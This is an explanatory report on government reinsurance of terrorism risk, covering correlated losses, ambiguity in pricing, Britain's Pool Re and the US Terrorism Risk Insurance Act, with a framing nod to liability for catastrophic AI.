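# Government reinsurance for terrorism and pandemics, and what it suggests for catastrophic AI liability

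## Why insurers withdraw from losses that strike everyone at once

Government reinsurance is insurance that a state provides to insurance companies so that they can cover losses they would otherwise refuse. Britain has had a scheme for terrorism since 1993, and the United States since 2002. After COVID-19, insurers and legislators proposed schemes for pandemics, and researchers have since proposed public cover for catastrophes that artificial intelligence might cause. The schemes differ a good deal, but they all respond to the same weakness in ordinary insurance, which works well when losses fall on a few customers at a time but badly when a loss falls on most of them together.

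### Premiums, pooling and capital

A policyholder pays a small, certain sum (the premium), and the insurer pays for an uncertain loss if it happens. To set the premium, insurers start from the expected loss, which is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size. *Paying the Price* (Kunreuther 1998), a study of American disaster insurance, gives the example of 100,000 wooden houses that together suffer $20 million of fire damage in a year. The "pure premium" is then $200 a house, and the insurer adds its expenses and profit.

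If fires are independent of one another, the average claim per house gets closer to $200 as the number of houses grows, even though nobody can predict which house will burn. Statisticians call this the law of large numbers, and insurers rely on it when they pool risks. Some years are still worse than expected, so an insurer also needs capital, which is money its owners put at risk to pay claims when premiums fall short. Regulators, rating agencies and the insurer's own managers decide how bad a year the company must be able to survive. European Union rules require insurers to be able to survive all but the worst year in 200.

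Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies, each with a 1% chance per year of a claim for 100,000. The expected loss is 1,000 per policy, or 10 million in total, whether or not the losses are independent, but the capital the insurer needs depends on how correlated they are. If the losses are independent, about 100 customers claim in a typical year, and no more than 127 claim in 199 years out of 200. The insurer can cover those years with 10 million in premiums and 2.7 million in capital. If the losses are perfectly correlated, nobody claims in 99 years out of 100, but in the remaining year all 10,000 customers claim, for a total of 1 billion. To be able to pay in 199 years out of 200, the insurer then needs 990 million in capital, roughly 370 times as much.

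Investors want a return for putting capital at risk. If they ask for 5% a year, the capital adds about 14 to each premium of 1,000 in the independent case and about 4,950 in the correlated one, so a customer with the same chance of loss would pay almost six times as much in the correlated case. *The Role of Insurance in Power-System Risk Management* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about electricity networks, where similar expected losses can require very different amounts of capital. In Kunreuther's account, the market disappears because few customers will accept a premium high enough to pay for the capital, and the insurer stops offering the cover.

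An insurer cannot solve the problem by saving premiums from quiet years. At 10 million a year, it would need 99 years to accumulate 990 million, and the loss would have about a 63% chance of occurring within that time.

### A little correlation is enough

Perfect correlation is an extreme case, but much weaker correlation also does damage. The usual measure of how far results stray from the expected figure is the variance, whose square root is the standard deviation. For *n* policies, each with variance σ² and with correlation ρ between every pair, the variance of the total loss *S* is

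Var(*S*) = *n*σ² + *n*(*n* − 1)ρσ²

The part without ρ grows in proportion to the number of policies. The part with ρ grows roughly with the square of that number, so it makes up most of the variance in a large portfolio. Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average loss per policy, σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*]. As *n* grows, this falls towards ρσ² but not below it. For a policy with a probability *p* of a single loss *L*, σ² is *L*²*p*(1 − *p*), which makes σ about 9,950 in the example above.

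| Correlation between any two policies | Standard deviation of the average loss, 10,000 policies | The same, 1,000,000 policies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 330 | 315 |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 995 |
| 1 | 9,950 | 9,950 |

The expected loss is 1,000 in every case. At a correlation of 0.01, which an insurer might easily miss in its records, the typical error is as large as the expected loss, and selling a hundred times as many policies barely reduces it.

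A peril that usually causes independent losses, such as house fire, can also cause many losses in a single event. Kunreuther notes that the Oakland fire of 1991 destroyed 1,941 single-unit dwellings, and that the New York fire of 1835 put most of the city's fire insurers out of business.

### How a loss passes through the layers

An insurer that does not want to carry all of a large loss can buy reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. In one of Kunreuther's examples the reinsurer pays an insurer's claims from a single disaster above $50 million, up to $100 million. The first $50 million is the insurer's retention, the part it must bear itself. Suppose that a disaster then does $200 million of damage to property that this insurer covers:

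- Policyholders bear, say, the first $20 million through their deductibles, the slice of each loss that a policy leaves with the customer. That leaves $180 million of insured claims.
- The insurer pays its retention of $50 million.
- The reinsurer pays the next $50 million. It may itself have bought reinsurance, known as retrocession, and so pass part of the bill to another company.
- The last $80 million comes back to the insurer, unless a government has promised to pay losses at that height. Such a promise is a backstop. Without one, the insurer pays out of its capital, and if the capital runs out some customers go unpaid.

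Reinsurance is pooling on a larger scale. A company that reinsures Florida against hurricanes and Japan against earthquakes can treat the two risks as nearly independent, even though losses on houses within each region are not. But if a single cause produces losses in many countries and many kinds of business in the same year, the reinsurer is in much the same position as the insurers it covers.

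### When nobody knows the probability

In 2022 the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), Britain's public-finance watchdog, described the risks that lead governments to guarantee insurers as "too large, too uncertain, or too highly correlated". Uncertainty about a probability is a separate difficulty from correlation, though people often confuse them. The older literature on insurability distinguished the two. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) condenses Berliner's 1982 criteria to six, which include independence of losses and, separately, the ability to assess probability and severity.

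Economists call a probability ambiguous when the data are too thin to estimate it or when experts disagree about it. Hogarth and Kunreuther (1992), in *Pricing Insurance and Warranties*, tried to measure its effect separately from that of correlation. They asked North American actuaries, the specialists who calculate premiums, to price a one-year warranty on a computer component that would cost $100 to repair. Some read that experts agreed on the chance of failure. Others received the same figure as a best estimate, with a warning that the experts disagreed and that they should have no confidence in it. The questionnaires also varied whether the component would fail at random in single machines, or in every machine if it failed in one. The replies, from 469 actuaries, gave these average ratios of expected loss to price (a lower figure means a dearer warranty):

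| | Independent failures | All fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Experts agree | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Experts disagree | 0.56 | 0.36 |

Ambiguity alone raised prices about as much as perfect correlation alone, and the two together raised them further. Six actuaries refused to insure at all, and five of them faced both ambiguity and perfect correlation. The extra charge for ambiguity when all the machines fail together is hard to explain with standard economic theory. In that case there are only two possible outcomes, so an insurer that maximises expected utility needs only its best estimate of the probability, and disagreement among experts should not affect its price.

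These were hypothetical prices from a postal survey that 42% of the actuaries answered, and a real market might correct them. But Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros (1993), in *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure*, found the same aversion among underwriters, who decide which risks to accept, and among reinsurers. Underwriters in a later survey wanted 1.43 to 1.77 times the ordinary premium to cover a factory against an earthquake whose probability and cost were both uncertain, although each ratio is based on 6 to 23 replies.

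Walker and Dietz (2012), in *Ambiguity and insurance*, suggest why a careful insurer might behave this way. In their model, the insurer must keep its chance of ruin below a fixed limit under every plausible estimate of the probabilities, not just on average. In the earlier example of 10,000 independent policies, the insurer needs 12.7 million in premiums and capital if the chance of a claim on each policy is forecast at 1%. If another respectable forecast puts that chance at 3%, Walker and Dietz's rule requires the insurer to have about 34.5 million, enough for the higher forecast, even if it thinks that forecast unlikely.

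Selling more policies doesn't help here either, because if the 3% forecast is right, it is right for every policy at once. Uncertainty about a probability that all customers share therefore acts like correlation, even when the losses are independent. This is one reason the two difficulties are easy to confuse.

### Causes nobody had listed

An insurer can refuse to cover a known peril that it cannot price, but it cannot make that choice about a cause of loss that nobody has thought of. Whether it must pay for such a loss depends on how the policy defines what it covers.

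Some property policies name the perils they cover, such as fire, storm and theft, and leave the customer to bear any other loss. An "all risks" policy instead covers any accidental loss unless an exclusion, a clause removing a particular cause, applies. American Law Reports' *Construction and Application of Fortuitous Event Provision of All Risk Insurance* (2025) states that under American law the exclusion must be specific. The loss must come from chance and generally from an outside cause, so a defect in the property itself does not qualify. But neither side needs to have foreseen the cause.

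The result is silent cover, meaning cover for a peril that a policy neither names nor excludes. The term spread because of concern about cyberattacks. *Cyber insurance underwriting risk* (2017), from Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, distinguished policies that expressly cover such attacks from those that do not mention them. The regulator expected insurers to reduce their unintended exposure to the latter, which they could do by charging for the peril and covering it openly, excluding it, or capping what they would pay. Silent cover is dangerous because the insurer has collected no premium for the peril and set aside no capital against it. The insurer may not know how many of its policies would pay out, or whether they would all do so at once. The regulator therefore wanted stress tests that added up losses across products, for events as rare as one in 200 years.

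An exclusion applies only to policies written after it is introduced. Most commercial policies run for a year, so when a cause they do not mention first does serious damage, insurers pay under the current policies and can exclude that cause at each renewal. This unstated cover can disappear across a whole market in about a year. Most American policies in force during the attacks of 11 September 2001, for example, did not mention terrorism.

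An insurer can also narrow a policy by setting conditions for a claim. Business interruption insurance replaces income that a firm loses when it cannot trade normally. Dixon and Morikawa explain in their 2021 RAND study, *Improving the Availability and Affordability of Pandemic Risk Insurance*, that American policies typically pay only when physical damage at the insured property causes the interruption, and that in recent years they have also excluded contagious disease. A loss may therefore fall outside the policy even where no exclusion applies, and much of the litigation over COVID-19 concerned such conditions.

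The same peril can be hard to insure for different reasons at different times. Before it first strikes, policies do not list it. Afterwards every insurer knows about it, but one event is poor evidence of how often it will recur, so its probability is ambiguous. Clearer policy wording can deal with the unlisted cause, and decades of data may settle the probability, but neither stops the losses from being correlated.

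### Moral hazard and contingent liabilities

Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. Kunreuther illustrates it with a customer whose chance of losing $100 is 10% without insurance and 30% with it. An insurer that charges $10, based on the 10% figure, loses $20 on average. Deductibles and retentions limit the problem by leaving part of each loss with whoever can prevent it. Moral hazard arises at every layer of cover, including the top one. HM Treasury's *Government as insurer of last resort* (2020) warns that public cover weakens private firms' incentive to guard against a risk, and recommends premiums that vary with the risk.

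A contingent liability is a sum that a government must pay only if a specified event happens. Its size depends heavily on how one measures it. If a state promised to pay the 990 million that the correlated portfolio above might need, the most likely cost in any year would be nothing, the expected cost 9.9 million and the maximum 990 million. British public accounts have valued contingent liabilities by the most likely outcome, while HM Treasury's database of new commitments records the most that the state might have to pay in a plausible worst case. UKGI's *Annual Report on the UK Government's Contingent Liabilities 2026* (2026), from the state-owned company that advises ministers on these commitments, uses expected cost. It puts the total at £268 billion on 31 March 2025, almost 70% of it for nuclear decommissioning and clinical negligence in the health service. A guarantee against a rare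 catastrophe adds little to a total measured by expected cost, even if the payment would be enormous.

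## Pool Re, Britain's terrorism reinsurer since 1993

Britain took on a contingent liability of this kind eight years before the attacks of 11 September 2001. In the early 1990s the Provisional IRA was bombing commercial districts in England as part of its campaign against British rule in Northern Ireland. On 10 April 1992, one of its bombs wrecked the Baltic Exchange, a shipping market in the City of London. Tom Clementi, who now runs Pool Re, called this attack the last straw for private companies (City AM, *Pool Re*). A second large bomb hit Bishopsgate, also in the City, in April 1993. According to HM Treasury's (2020) call for evidence on the scheme, reinsurers withdrew because they thought terrorism too expensive to cover and too difficult to model. Without reinsurance, insurers were unwilling to keep covering commercial buildings against bombs.

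The *Reinsurance (Acts of Terrorism) Act 1993* became law on 27 May 1993. It authorises the government to spend public money on reinsuring terrorism losses in Great Britain, but not in Northern Ireland, and it allowed agreements to cover attacks that had already happened. Insurers set up Pool Re, the company the government would back. It is a mutual, owned by its customers. In March 2026 it had 114 members, including about 95% of Britain's commercial property insurers. The government meant its support to last only until reinsurers returned.

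### How a claim reaches the Treasury

A firm that wants terrorism cover usually buys it as an addition to its property policy, and any member of Pool Re must offer it on request. After a suspected attack, Pool Re asks the Treasury to certify the event as an act of terrorism. The Treasury has 21 days to decide, and a tribunal settles disputes. According to Pool Re's 2024 brochure *Building resilience against terrorism risk*, the terrorism cover pays if the Treasury certifies the event, and the ordinary property policy pays if it declines, because that policy's terrorism exclusion then does not apply.

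Certification therefore hurts a firm that has property insurance but no terrorism cover. It could claim for an ordinary arson attack, but not for one that the Treasury has certified as terrorism. A 2025 Pool Re consultation found that 19 out of 20 small and medium-sized businesses were in this position, so a broad reading of "terrorism" can leave many of them worse off.

Once the Treasury has certified an event, several layers of private money pay before the state lends anything. The accounts that Pool Re (2026) published in July give their size on 31 March 2026:

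| Layer, from the bottom | Size | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Members' retentions | £0.45bn | £0.45bn |
| Pool Re's fund, first part | £0.45bn | £0.90bn |
| Catastrophe bond | £0.10bn | £1.00bn |
| Commercial retrocession | £2.75bn | £3.75bn |
| Pool Re's fund, the rest | £6.99bn | £10.74bn |
| Past fees that the Treasury holds to Pool Re's credit | £2.37bn | £13.11bn |
| Treasury loan | No limit | No limit |

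Each insurer has its own retention, and together these total £0.45 billion. If an attack damages property insured by only a few companies, only their retentions apply, so Pool Re starts to pay at a lower total loss. Investors in the catastrophe bond deposit money in advance, earn interest on it, and lose it if claims are high enough. The bond pays a third of losses between £700 million and £1 billion, and Pool Re's fund pays the other two thirds.

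Pool Re has bought retrocession from commercial reinsurers since 2015. Its cover grew from £1.8 billion that year to £2.4 billion by 2020, and later to £2.75 billion (Insurance Journal, 2025). The latest renewal, in March 2026, involved 65 reinsurers (Gallin, 2026, *Pool Re finalises renewal of £2.75bn retrocession placement*).

Suppose an attack causes £20 billion of insured damage. The members, Pool Re, the bondholders and the reinsurers together pay £10.74 billion. The Treasury then returns the £2.37 billion of past fees and lends the remaining £6.89 billion. Pool Re describes the whole £13.1 billion below the loan as protection for the taxpayer. This slightly overstates the protection, because Pool Re's own brochure notes that the government can spend the fees on public services, and the Treasury would then have to find the money again. In its final report on a review of the scheme, HM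 Treasury (2022) estimated that Pool Re would need money from the Treasury once losses passed £9.5 billion, and that the guarantee would apply above £11 billion. Those thresholds are now about £10.7 billion and £13.1 billion.

The loan allows Pool Re to promise unlimited cover. Unlike an insurer, a government can pay first and collect the premiums afterwards, which spreads the loss over future policyholders. But repayment could be slow. Members paid Pool Re £266.7 million in premiums in the year to March 2026, and at that rate a debt of £6.89 billion would take about 26 years of premiums to repay, even without interest, expenses or another attack. Pool Re could raise its prices, but some customers would then drop the cover. Repayment is also uncertain. Pool Re's retrocession agreement with the Treasury leaves some of the terms to later negotiation, and if the agreement ends in certain circumstances,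 the Treasury cannot reclaim what it has paid.

### What Pool Re pays for the guarantee

Pool Re gives the Treasury half of its premiums and a quarter of its annual surplus, under terms they renegotiated in 2014. In 2025–26 these payments were £131.9 million and £101.2 million, which together equalled 87% of the year's premiums. Pool Re could afford this because it made £493.5 million on its investments. It also paid its members a dividend of £86.4 million. Pool Re owes the Treasury no fee unless its own funds exceed £1 billion, so the payments would stop after a very large loss.

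The British Treasury does better than the American programme, created in 2002, which charges insurers nothing in advance. But the Treasury's fee is not based on any estimate of how likely it is to have to lend to Pool Re. A good year on the stock market raises the fee even though the risk of attack has not changed. HM Treasury also noted in its review that if members kept more of the losses from conventional bombs, they would pass less premium to Pool Re, and the Treasury's income would fall quickly while its exposure to an extreme attack would hardly change.

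Commercial reinsurers received £52.2 million in 2025–26 for covering losses between £1 billion and £3.75 billion. Unlimited cover above £13.1 billion has no market price, so it is hard to tell whether the Treasury charges too much or too little for it.

### Gaps in the cover

The 1993 Act originally applied to property damage and resulting losses. It defines terrorism as acts by people on behalf of, or in connection with, an organisation that tries to overthrow or influence a government by force or violence. The definition does not mention weapons, so Pool Re and the Treasury could add new methods of attack by amending their contract, without going back to Parliament. After 11 September 2001 they extended the scheme to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. HM Treasury dated this change to 2003 in its call for evidence but to 2002 in its later report. In April 2018 Pool Re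 and the Treasury added physical damage caused by a cyberattack.

The attackers at London Bridge on 3 June 2017 used a van and knives and did little damage to buildings, but police cordons kept businesses around Borough Market shut for days. Their lost income did not result from damage to property, so the Act gave the government no power to reinsure it, and changing a contract could not fix that. Ministers announced in March 2018 that they would amend the Act, and the change received Royal Assent on 12 February 2019, according to a written statement in Hansard (2019). Section 21 of the *Counter-Terrorism and Border Security Act 2019* extended the losses the government could reinsure to include those from any business interruption in Great Britain that results from terrorism. The law firm Pinsent Masons explained that businesses forced to close inside a cordon during a long investigation might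 then be able to claim.

The amendment came 20 months after the attack, and it helps only firms that buy the new cover. To encourage more firms to buy it, Pool Re has since cut its price for this cover by 60%. It also now lets small firms buy it even if they have not bought similar cover for other perils.

The definition also requires a link to an organisation, which is a difficulty because some attackers act alone. Pool Re and its members considered replacing the definition but preferred to have it clarified. In guidance published in 2025–26, the Treasury confirmed that one person can commit an act of terrorism under the scheme if they are connected to a qualifying organisation. It also confirmed that the scheme may cover hoaxes.

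On 23 March 2026 an arson attack at the Machzike Hadath Synagogue in Golders Green, north London, burned three ambulances and damaged the building. The Treasury certified the attack as terrorism on 14 April. The claim was well within the insurer's retention, so Pool Re paid nothing, but the loss counted towards the amount the insurer had to bear that year.

### Claims since 1993

By 31 March 2026 Pool Re had paid £634 million for 13 certified events, and it has never drawn on the government's guarantee. In 2022 the OBR gave a higher total of £1.25 billion for 17 attacks, and City AM used the same figures. Pool Re's brochure also gives £1.25 billion, but that sum is adjusted for inflation and covers 13 events. The adjustment accounts for most of the difference in money, but not for the four extra attacks.

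Pool Re now receives almost no claims. It had only one in the nine years before 2025–26, for £787,000 in 2017, and City AM reports that the last attack it paid for was that year's Manchester Arena bombing. Pool Re's chief underwriter, Jonathan Gray, notes in the 2026 annual report that attackers have moved away from large bombs towards attacks on people. Because the scheme insures property and business income, not lives, this change partly explains its low claims.

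The Treasury has so far received nearly four times as much in fees as Pool Re has paid in claims, but this is weak evidence that the fee is high enough. A guarantee against a rare catastrophe makes money every year until the catastrophe happens, even if the fee is far too low. Pool Re's claims over 33 years total less than the £1 billion at which its commercial retrocession now begins. Those years of low claims also gave Pool Re time to build up its fund. The OBR warned that a similar scheme for cyberattacks might not have that time.

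### The review of 2020–22

The Treasury reviews the scheme every five years. In the review that began in September 2020, it considered whether private companies could take back the risk of conventional bombs, leaving the state to guarantee only more extreme kinds of attack. Pool Re would then have needed capital of its own. Regulators do not require it to hold any because the state's guarantee is unlimited, an exemption that now runs until 2031. The reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter estimated that Pool Re would need £12.5 billion for conventional attacks alone under the standard regulatory formula, when its fund stood at about £6.9 billion. A more sophisticated calculation might have lowered the requirement considerably, but the Treasury concluded that the fund would still fall short. It also did not want Pool Re to depend on buying more reinsurance, which would become scarce and expensive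 after a large attack.

The Treasury also looked at capping its guarantee at £30 billion or £100 billion. Pool Re could have kept its exemption from capital rules if it had capped its own promises to match. It could have done this by selling less cover, which would have defeated the purpose of the scheme, or by giving each policyholder a share of a limited fund. If the cap were £30 billion and claims came to £40 billion, everyone would receive 75% of their loss. But nobody could calculate that percentage until total claims were known, so the Treasury expected payments to be slow just when firms needed the money.

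The Treasury rejected a proposal to exclude nuclear attacks, the most expensive peril in the contract, because private insurers offer almost no nuclear cover and many investors insist on comprehensive terrorism insurance. The Treasury would also have lost the fee for a risk it might have to bear anyway, since a government would be under heavy pressure to help after a nuclear attack, whatever its contracts said.

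The unlimited guarantee therefore stayed, with conditions. Pool Re must keep trying to return risk to private companies, and it may not run down its reserves without permission. The Treasury also asked for the power to give Pool Re binding directions, and Parliament has since added that power to the 1993 Act.

The review did less to reduce the number of firms without cover. Insurers and others who gave evidence estimated that only 10% to 20% of eligible businesses bought terrorism cover. The Treasury refused to make cover compulsory, arguing that Britain does not compel anyone to insure their own property or profits. It agreed instead to a 20% cut in Pool Re's prices. According to the 2026 annual report, the reductions that took effect in October 2022 averaged 14% and reached 30% outside urban areas.

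### The change to a treaty in April 2025

Until 2025 Pool Re reinsured terrorism cover one policy at a time. Members passed on to Pool Re every policy they sold, and Pool Re had to accept it. The price depended mainly on which of four geographical zones the property was in. Since 1 April 2025 Pool Re has instead covered each member's total terrorism losses over a year, above a retention that the member chooses, under what insurers call an aggregate excess of loss treaty. If a member has a retention of £10 million, and three certified attacks in a year cost it £4 million, £5 million and £6 million, it bears the first £10 million and Pool Re pays the other £5 million. The price now depends on a model of everything the member insures, which uses much more detailed location data.

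Members can also choose one retention for conventional attacks and another for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber attacks, as Pool Re (2025) explained when the treaty began. This addresses a concern insurers raised in the Treasury's review. They were willing to keep more of the losses from conventional attacks, but a single retention would also have made them keep more of the losses they could not model, and some would have preferred to sell less cover. Clementi (2023), in *Pool Re Presentation to the ACRSM*, described the long-term aim as government support only where there is a genuine market failure. The change did not affect the unlimited cover or the definition of terrorism, as Pool Re (2024) had assured members beforehand.

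Pool Re reports that total retentions rose from £275 million before the treaty to £452 million in April 2025 and £536 million a year later. The first increase may be smaller than it looks. In 2020 the Treasury put retentions at £250 million for a single event and £410 million for a whole year. The £275 million seems to be a later single-event figure, whereas the new retentions apply to a year's losses. If so, it is fairer to compare the £452 million with the £420 million that members retained in 2022.

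In April 2026 Pool Re used the new arrangement to address the lack of cover among small firms. It now gives members a discount if they include terrorism in their standard small-business policies at little or no extra cost. Pool Re estimates that insurers need six to nine months to change their products, so it is too early to judge the results. Pool Re also issued a second £100 million catastrophe bond that month, alongside the one in the table.

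### Whether the guarantee keeps private reinsurers out

Pool Re has an unlimited state guarantee and needs no capital, so it can undercut competitors that must pay investors for theirs. Its rules also make competition harder. Members must reinsure all their terrorism business with Pool Re, and a customer that buys cover from a member must buy it for all its eligible properties or none. A private reinsurer therefore cannot offer to cover only the small-town warehouses that a member insures.

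The Office of Fair Trading, then Britain's competition regulator, concluded that some of the rules appreciably restricted competition but qualified for an exemption. In 2004 it accepted that, without these rules, insurers would keep the safest properties and pass the riskiest to Pool Re. The scheme would then collect less premium for a worse set of risks, and the Treasury would be more likely to have to lend it money.

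In its own review, HM Treasury found little evidence that the rules were suppressing a private market. None of the 53 responses it received asked for the rules to be removed, and other reinsurers described them as normal practice. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because nearly all commercial property insurers are members of Pool Re and receive its dividends, and many reinsurers sell it retrocession, so few of them had a reason to complain. A rule that prevents members from using a competitor also makes it hard to tell how much demand there would be for one.

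Pool Re replies that it has helped private cover to grow. Its purchases of retrocession have risen by about half since 2015, and the risk-adjusted price fell by 14% at the 2026 renewal, which suggests that reinsurers are keen to sell. The Treasury also acknowledges that some businesses now buy terrorism insurance that does not rely on Pool Re. Private companies could perhaps carry more of the risk of conventional attacks. But the layer that reinsurers sell to Pool Re has a fixed limit, and they have had no claims to pay on it during this period. Respondents to the Treasury's review expected affordable reinsurance to become scarcer after a major attack, as it did in 1992.

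## How the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Act divides a loss

Before 11 September 2001, American insurers covered terrorism in their ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge. Some policies mentioned terrorism, and others covered it because no exclusion applied, according to Hemenway's *Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Prompted by 9/11 Still Waits for Reauthorization* (2026). The attacks caused insured losses of about $59 billion in 2024 dollars. Reinsurers paid about two-thirds of this, or some $39 billion, according to the *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) by the Federal Insurance Office, the part of the US Treasury that helps run the program.

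Insurers and reinsurers then began to exclude terrorism from commercial policies. Insurers could not exclude it from workers' compensation, the insurance that pays employees injured at work, because state laws require that insurance to cover terrorism. The laws also set no limit on what the insurer owes, so a company that insured the staff of a large office tower still faced a very large loss from a single attack.

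Congress intervened mainly because it feared for the wider economy. In the findings at the start of the Act, it warned that a lack of cover "could seriously hamper ongoing and planned construction", raise rents sharply and suppress business activity. A bank that lends against a building usually wants it insured, because the building is the bank's security. The Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA)* (2026) mentions the same fear about lending. Lenders, who benefit from the scheme, still make this argument. In a letter printed in the Congressional Record (2026), the Mortgage Bankers Association warned that a gap in terrorism cover would make commercial buildings harder to finance and sell. The economic case for the Act was mostly a forecast. These sources explain how missing insurance could stop a project, but they don't count the buildings or loans that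 it did stop.

The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act became law in November 2002. It requires insurers to offer terrorism cover and commits the government to paying part of the claims if an attack is large enough. Insurers pay no premium for this support, whereas Pool Re charges them one. Congress meant the scheme to last three years, to give insurers time to collect data and find enough private capital to carry the risk themselves.

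### Which losses qualify

The duty to offer cover applies to most kinds of commercial property and liability insurance, including fire, marine, aircraft, product liability and workers' compensation policies. In 2016 the Treasury confirmed that it also applies to cyber liability policies. The scheme excludes life, health, home and professional liability insurance. Insurers received $327 billion in premiums for eligible policies in 2025.

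An insurer must offer terrorism cover on terms that do not differ materially from those for other causes of loss. It can set the price, subject to state rules. The customer can refuse the offer and then negotiate narrower cover with the insurer. The ordinary policy's exclusions therefore usually apply to terrorism too. For example, an insurer whose policies exclude radioactive contamination from any cause does not have to pay for contamination by terrorists, so the government has no payment to share.

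The government pays only for attacks that the Treasury Secretary has certified as terrorism, after consulting the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security. The attack must be violent, or dangerous to life, property or infrastructure. It must cause damage in the United States, or to some aircraft, ships and diplomatic missions abroad. The attackers must be trying to coerce the American public or to influence the government by coercion. A person acting alone can meet this definition, which avoids the difficulty created by Britain's requirement of a link to an organisation. The Treasury Secretary cannot certify an attack that is part of a war declared by Congress, except for workers' compensation claims.

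The Secretary also cannot certify an attack that causes losses of less than $5 million. Under Treasury rules, losses that customers bear because of policy exclusions or deductibles count toward this minimum, since it measures the size of the event. Only what insurers owe counts toward the tests applied after certification.

Unlike the British scheme, the American Act sets no deadline for the Treasury Secretary to decide whether to certify an attack. No Secretary has yet certified one, so insurers have no precedent for how long the decision would take.

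### How an insurer and the government share a loss

After an attack, insurers pay their customers first and then apply to the Treasury for reimbursement. Each insurer has a deductible equal to 20% of its premiums from eligible policies in the previous calendar year. The government pays 80% of the insurer's losses above that amount, and the insurer pays the remaining 20%. The Treasury treats affiliated companies as a single insurer.

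Suppose an insurer received $1 billion in eligible premiums last year and an attack costs it $500 million. Its deductible is $200 million, which leaves $300 million. The government pays 80% of that, or $240 million. The insurer pays the other $60 million plus its deductible, for a total of $260 million.

In general, if *P* is the insurer's eligible premium and its loss *L* is greater than 0.2*P*, then

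Government's payment = 0.8(*L* − 0.2*P*)

The insurer's share of the total falls as the loss grows, although it never falls below 20%:

| Loss to an insurer with $1bn of eligible premium | Insurer pays | Government pays | Insurer's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200m | $200m | $0 | 100% |
| $500m | $260m | $240m | 52% |
| $1bn | $360m | $640m | 36% |
| $2bn | $560m | $1,440m | 28% |

The deductible is large compared with what insurers earn from terrorism cover. The Federal Insurance Office estimates that insurers received about $64.1 billion for terrorism cover between 2003 and 2025, or between 1% and 2% of all their premiums from eligible policies. The estimate excludes captive insurers, which companies set up to insure themselves. At that rate, an insurer with $1 billion in eligible premiums earns $10 million to $20 million a year from terrorism cover, so its $200 million deductible equals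 10 to 20 years of that income. The insurer can buy private reinsurance for the deductible and for its 20% share of the losses above it.

The government pays nothing unless the whole industry's insured losses from certified attacks exceed $200 million in a calendar year. Once losses pass this trigger, the government calculates its payments from each insurer's own deductible, not from the $200 million. For example, a small insurer with $50 million in eligible premiums might lose $100 million in an attack. It would receive nothing if the industry's losses for the year totaled $199 million, but $72 million if they totaled $201 million, which is 80% of its loss above a deductible of $10 million. A small insurer's survival could therefore depend on a $2 million difference in other insurers' losses. The trigger matters less to a large insurer, because its own deductible may well exceed $200 million.

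The government's bill also depends on how many insurers share the losses, because the Act protects individual insurers from very large losses of their own. Suppose an attack causes $10 billion of insured losses, and each insurer involved has $10 billion in eligible premiums and therefore a $2 billion deductible. If one company insured everything, the government would pay $6.4 billion. If ten companies each lost $1 billion, the total would be the same, but none would reach its deductible and the government would pay nothing.

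The free reinsurance creates some moral hazard. A company that insures many buildings in central Manhattan is much more likely to need federal money than one that collects the same premiums from farms, but neither pays for the protection. They also have the same deductible, because it depends on premiums and not on exposure to terrorism. An insurer still has reasons to be careful, because it bears losses up to the deductible and a fifth of the rest. But beyond the deductible, it saves only 20 cents for each dollar of damage it avoids.

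### The $100 billion cap

The Treasury cannot pay for any part of a year's insured losses above $100 billion. An insurer that has met its deductible doesn't have to pay for losses above that figure either, so its customers bear them. The $100 billion includes what insurers pay, and the government pays at most 80% of losses above the deductibles, so the government will always pay less than $80 billion for a year's losses.

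If losses seem likely to exceed the cap, the Secretary must notify Congress and decide how to divide the available money. If claims totaled $125 billion and the Secretary reduced them all by the same proportion, each customer would receive 80% of what their policy promised. Payments could also be slow, as HM Treasury feared when it considered a cap for Pool Re. The American cap firmly limits the government's liability, but the owner of a fully insured building could still lose a good part of the building's value in the worst attacks.

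### How the government recovers its money

The Act lets the government recover its payments after an attack, a process called recoupment. Insurers add a surcharge to later policies and send the money to the Treasury. Every customer who buys an eligible kind of insurance has to pay the surcharge, including those who declined terrorism cover. Every insurer with eligible business has to collect it, even if it received no government money. The Treasury Secretary can set different surcharges for different kinds of insurance and different parts of the country.

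Some of this recovery is mandatory. The amount depends on the industry's aggregate retention, a figure that the Treasury works out each year by averaging insurers' total deductibles over the previous three years. It was about $53.3 billion for 2025 and is $58.7 billion for 2026. The Congressional Research Service sets out the calculation. The Treasury starts with the aggregate retention or the year's total insured losses, whichever is lower, and subtracts the losses that insurers bore themselves. It must then collect 140% of the difference. If *L* is now the whole industry's insured loss, *F* the federal payments and *R* the aggregate retention, then

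Mandatory surcharges = 1.4 × [min(*R*, *L*) − (*L* − *F*)]

If the part in square brackets is negative, nothing is mandatory. The following cases use the retention for 2025:

| Insured losses | Federal payments | Insurers bear | Mandatory surcharges | Surcharges minus federal payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30bn | $12bn | $18bn | $16.8bn | +$4.8bn |
| $70bn | $30bn | $40bn | $18.6bn | −$11.4bn |
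| $100bn | $40bn | $60bn | $0 | −$40bn |

In the first case, the $30 billion loss is below $53.3 billion, so the calculation starts from the full loss. Subtracting the $18 billion that insurers bore leaves the $12 billion that the government paid. The Treasury must collect 140% of that, or $16.8 billion. If it collected this over three years, the surcharge would be $5.6 billion a year, about 1.7% of the eligible premiums that insurers received in 2025. A firm that spends $10,000 a year on eligible insurance would pay about $170 more each year.

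In the $70 billion case, insurers bore $13.3 billion less than the retention, and the Treasury must collect 140% of that shortfall. In the $100 billion case, insurers bore $60 billion, more than the retention, so the Treasury does not have to recover any of the $40 billion it paid.

The Secretary may choose to recover payments beyond the mandatory amount through a surcharge of up to 3% of premiums. At 2025 premiums, this would raise at most $9.8 billion a year, so recovering $40 billion would take more than four years. A Secretary might also hesitate to make insurance more expensive while the economy was still recovering from such an attack. Taxpayers might therefore bear much of the cost of an extreme attack, even though they would make a profit after a moderate one.

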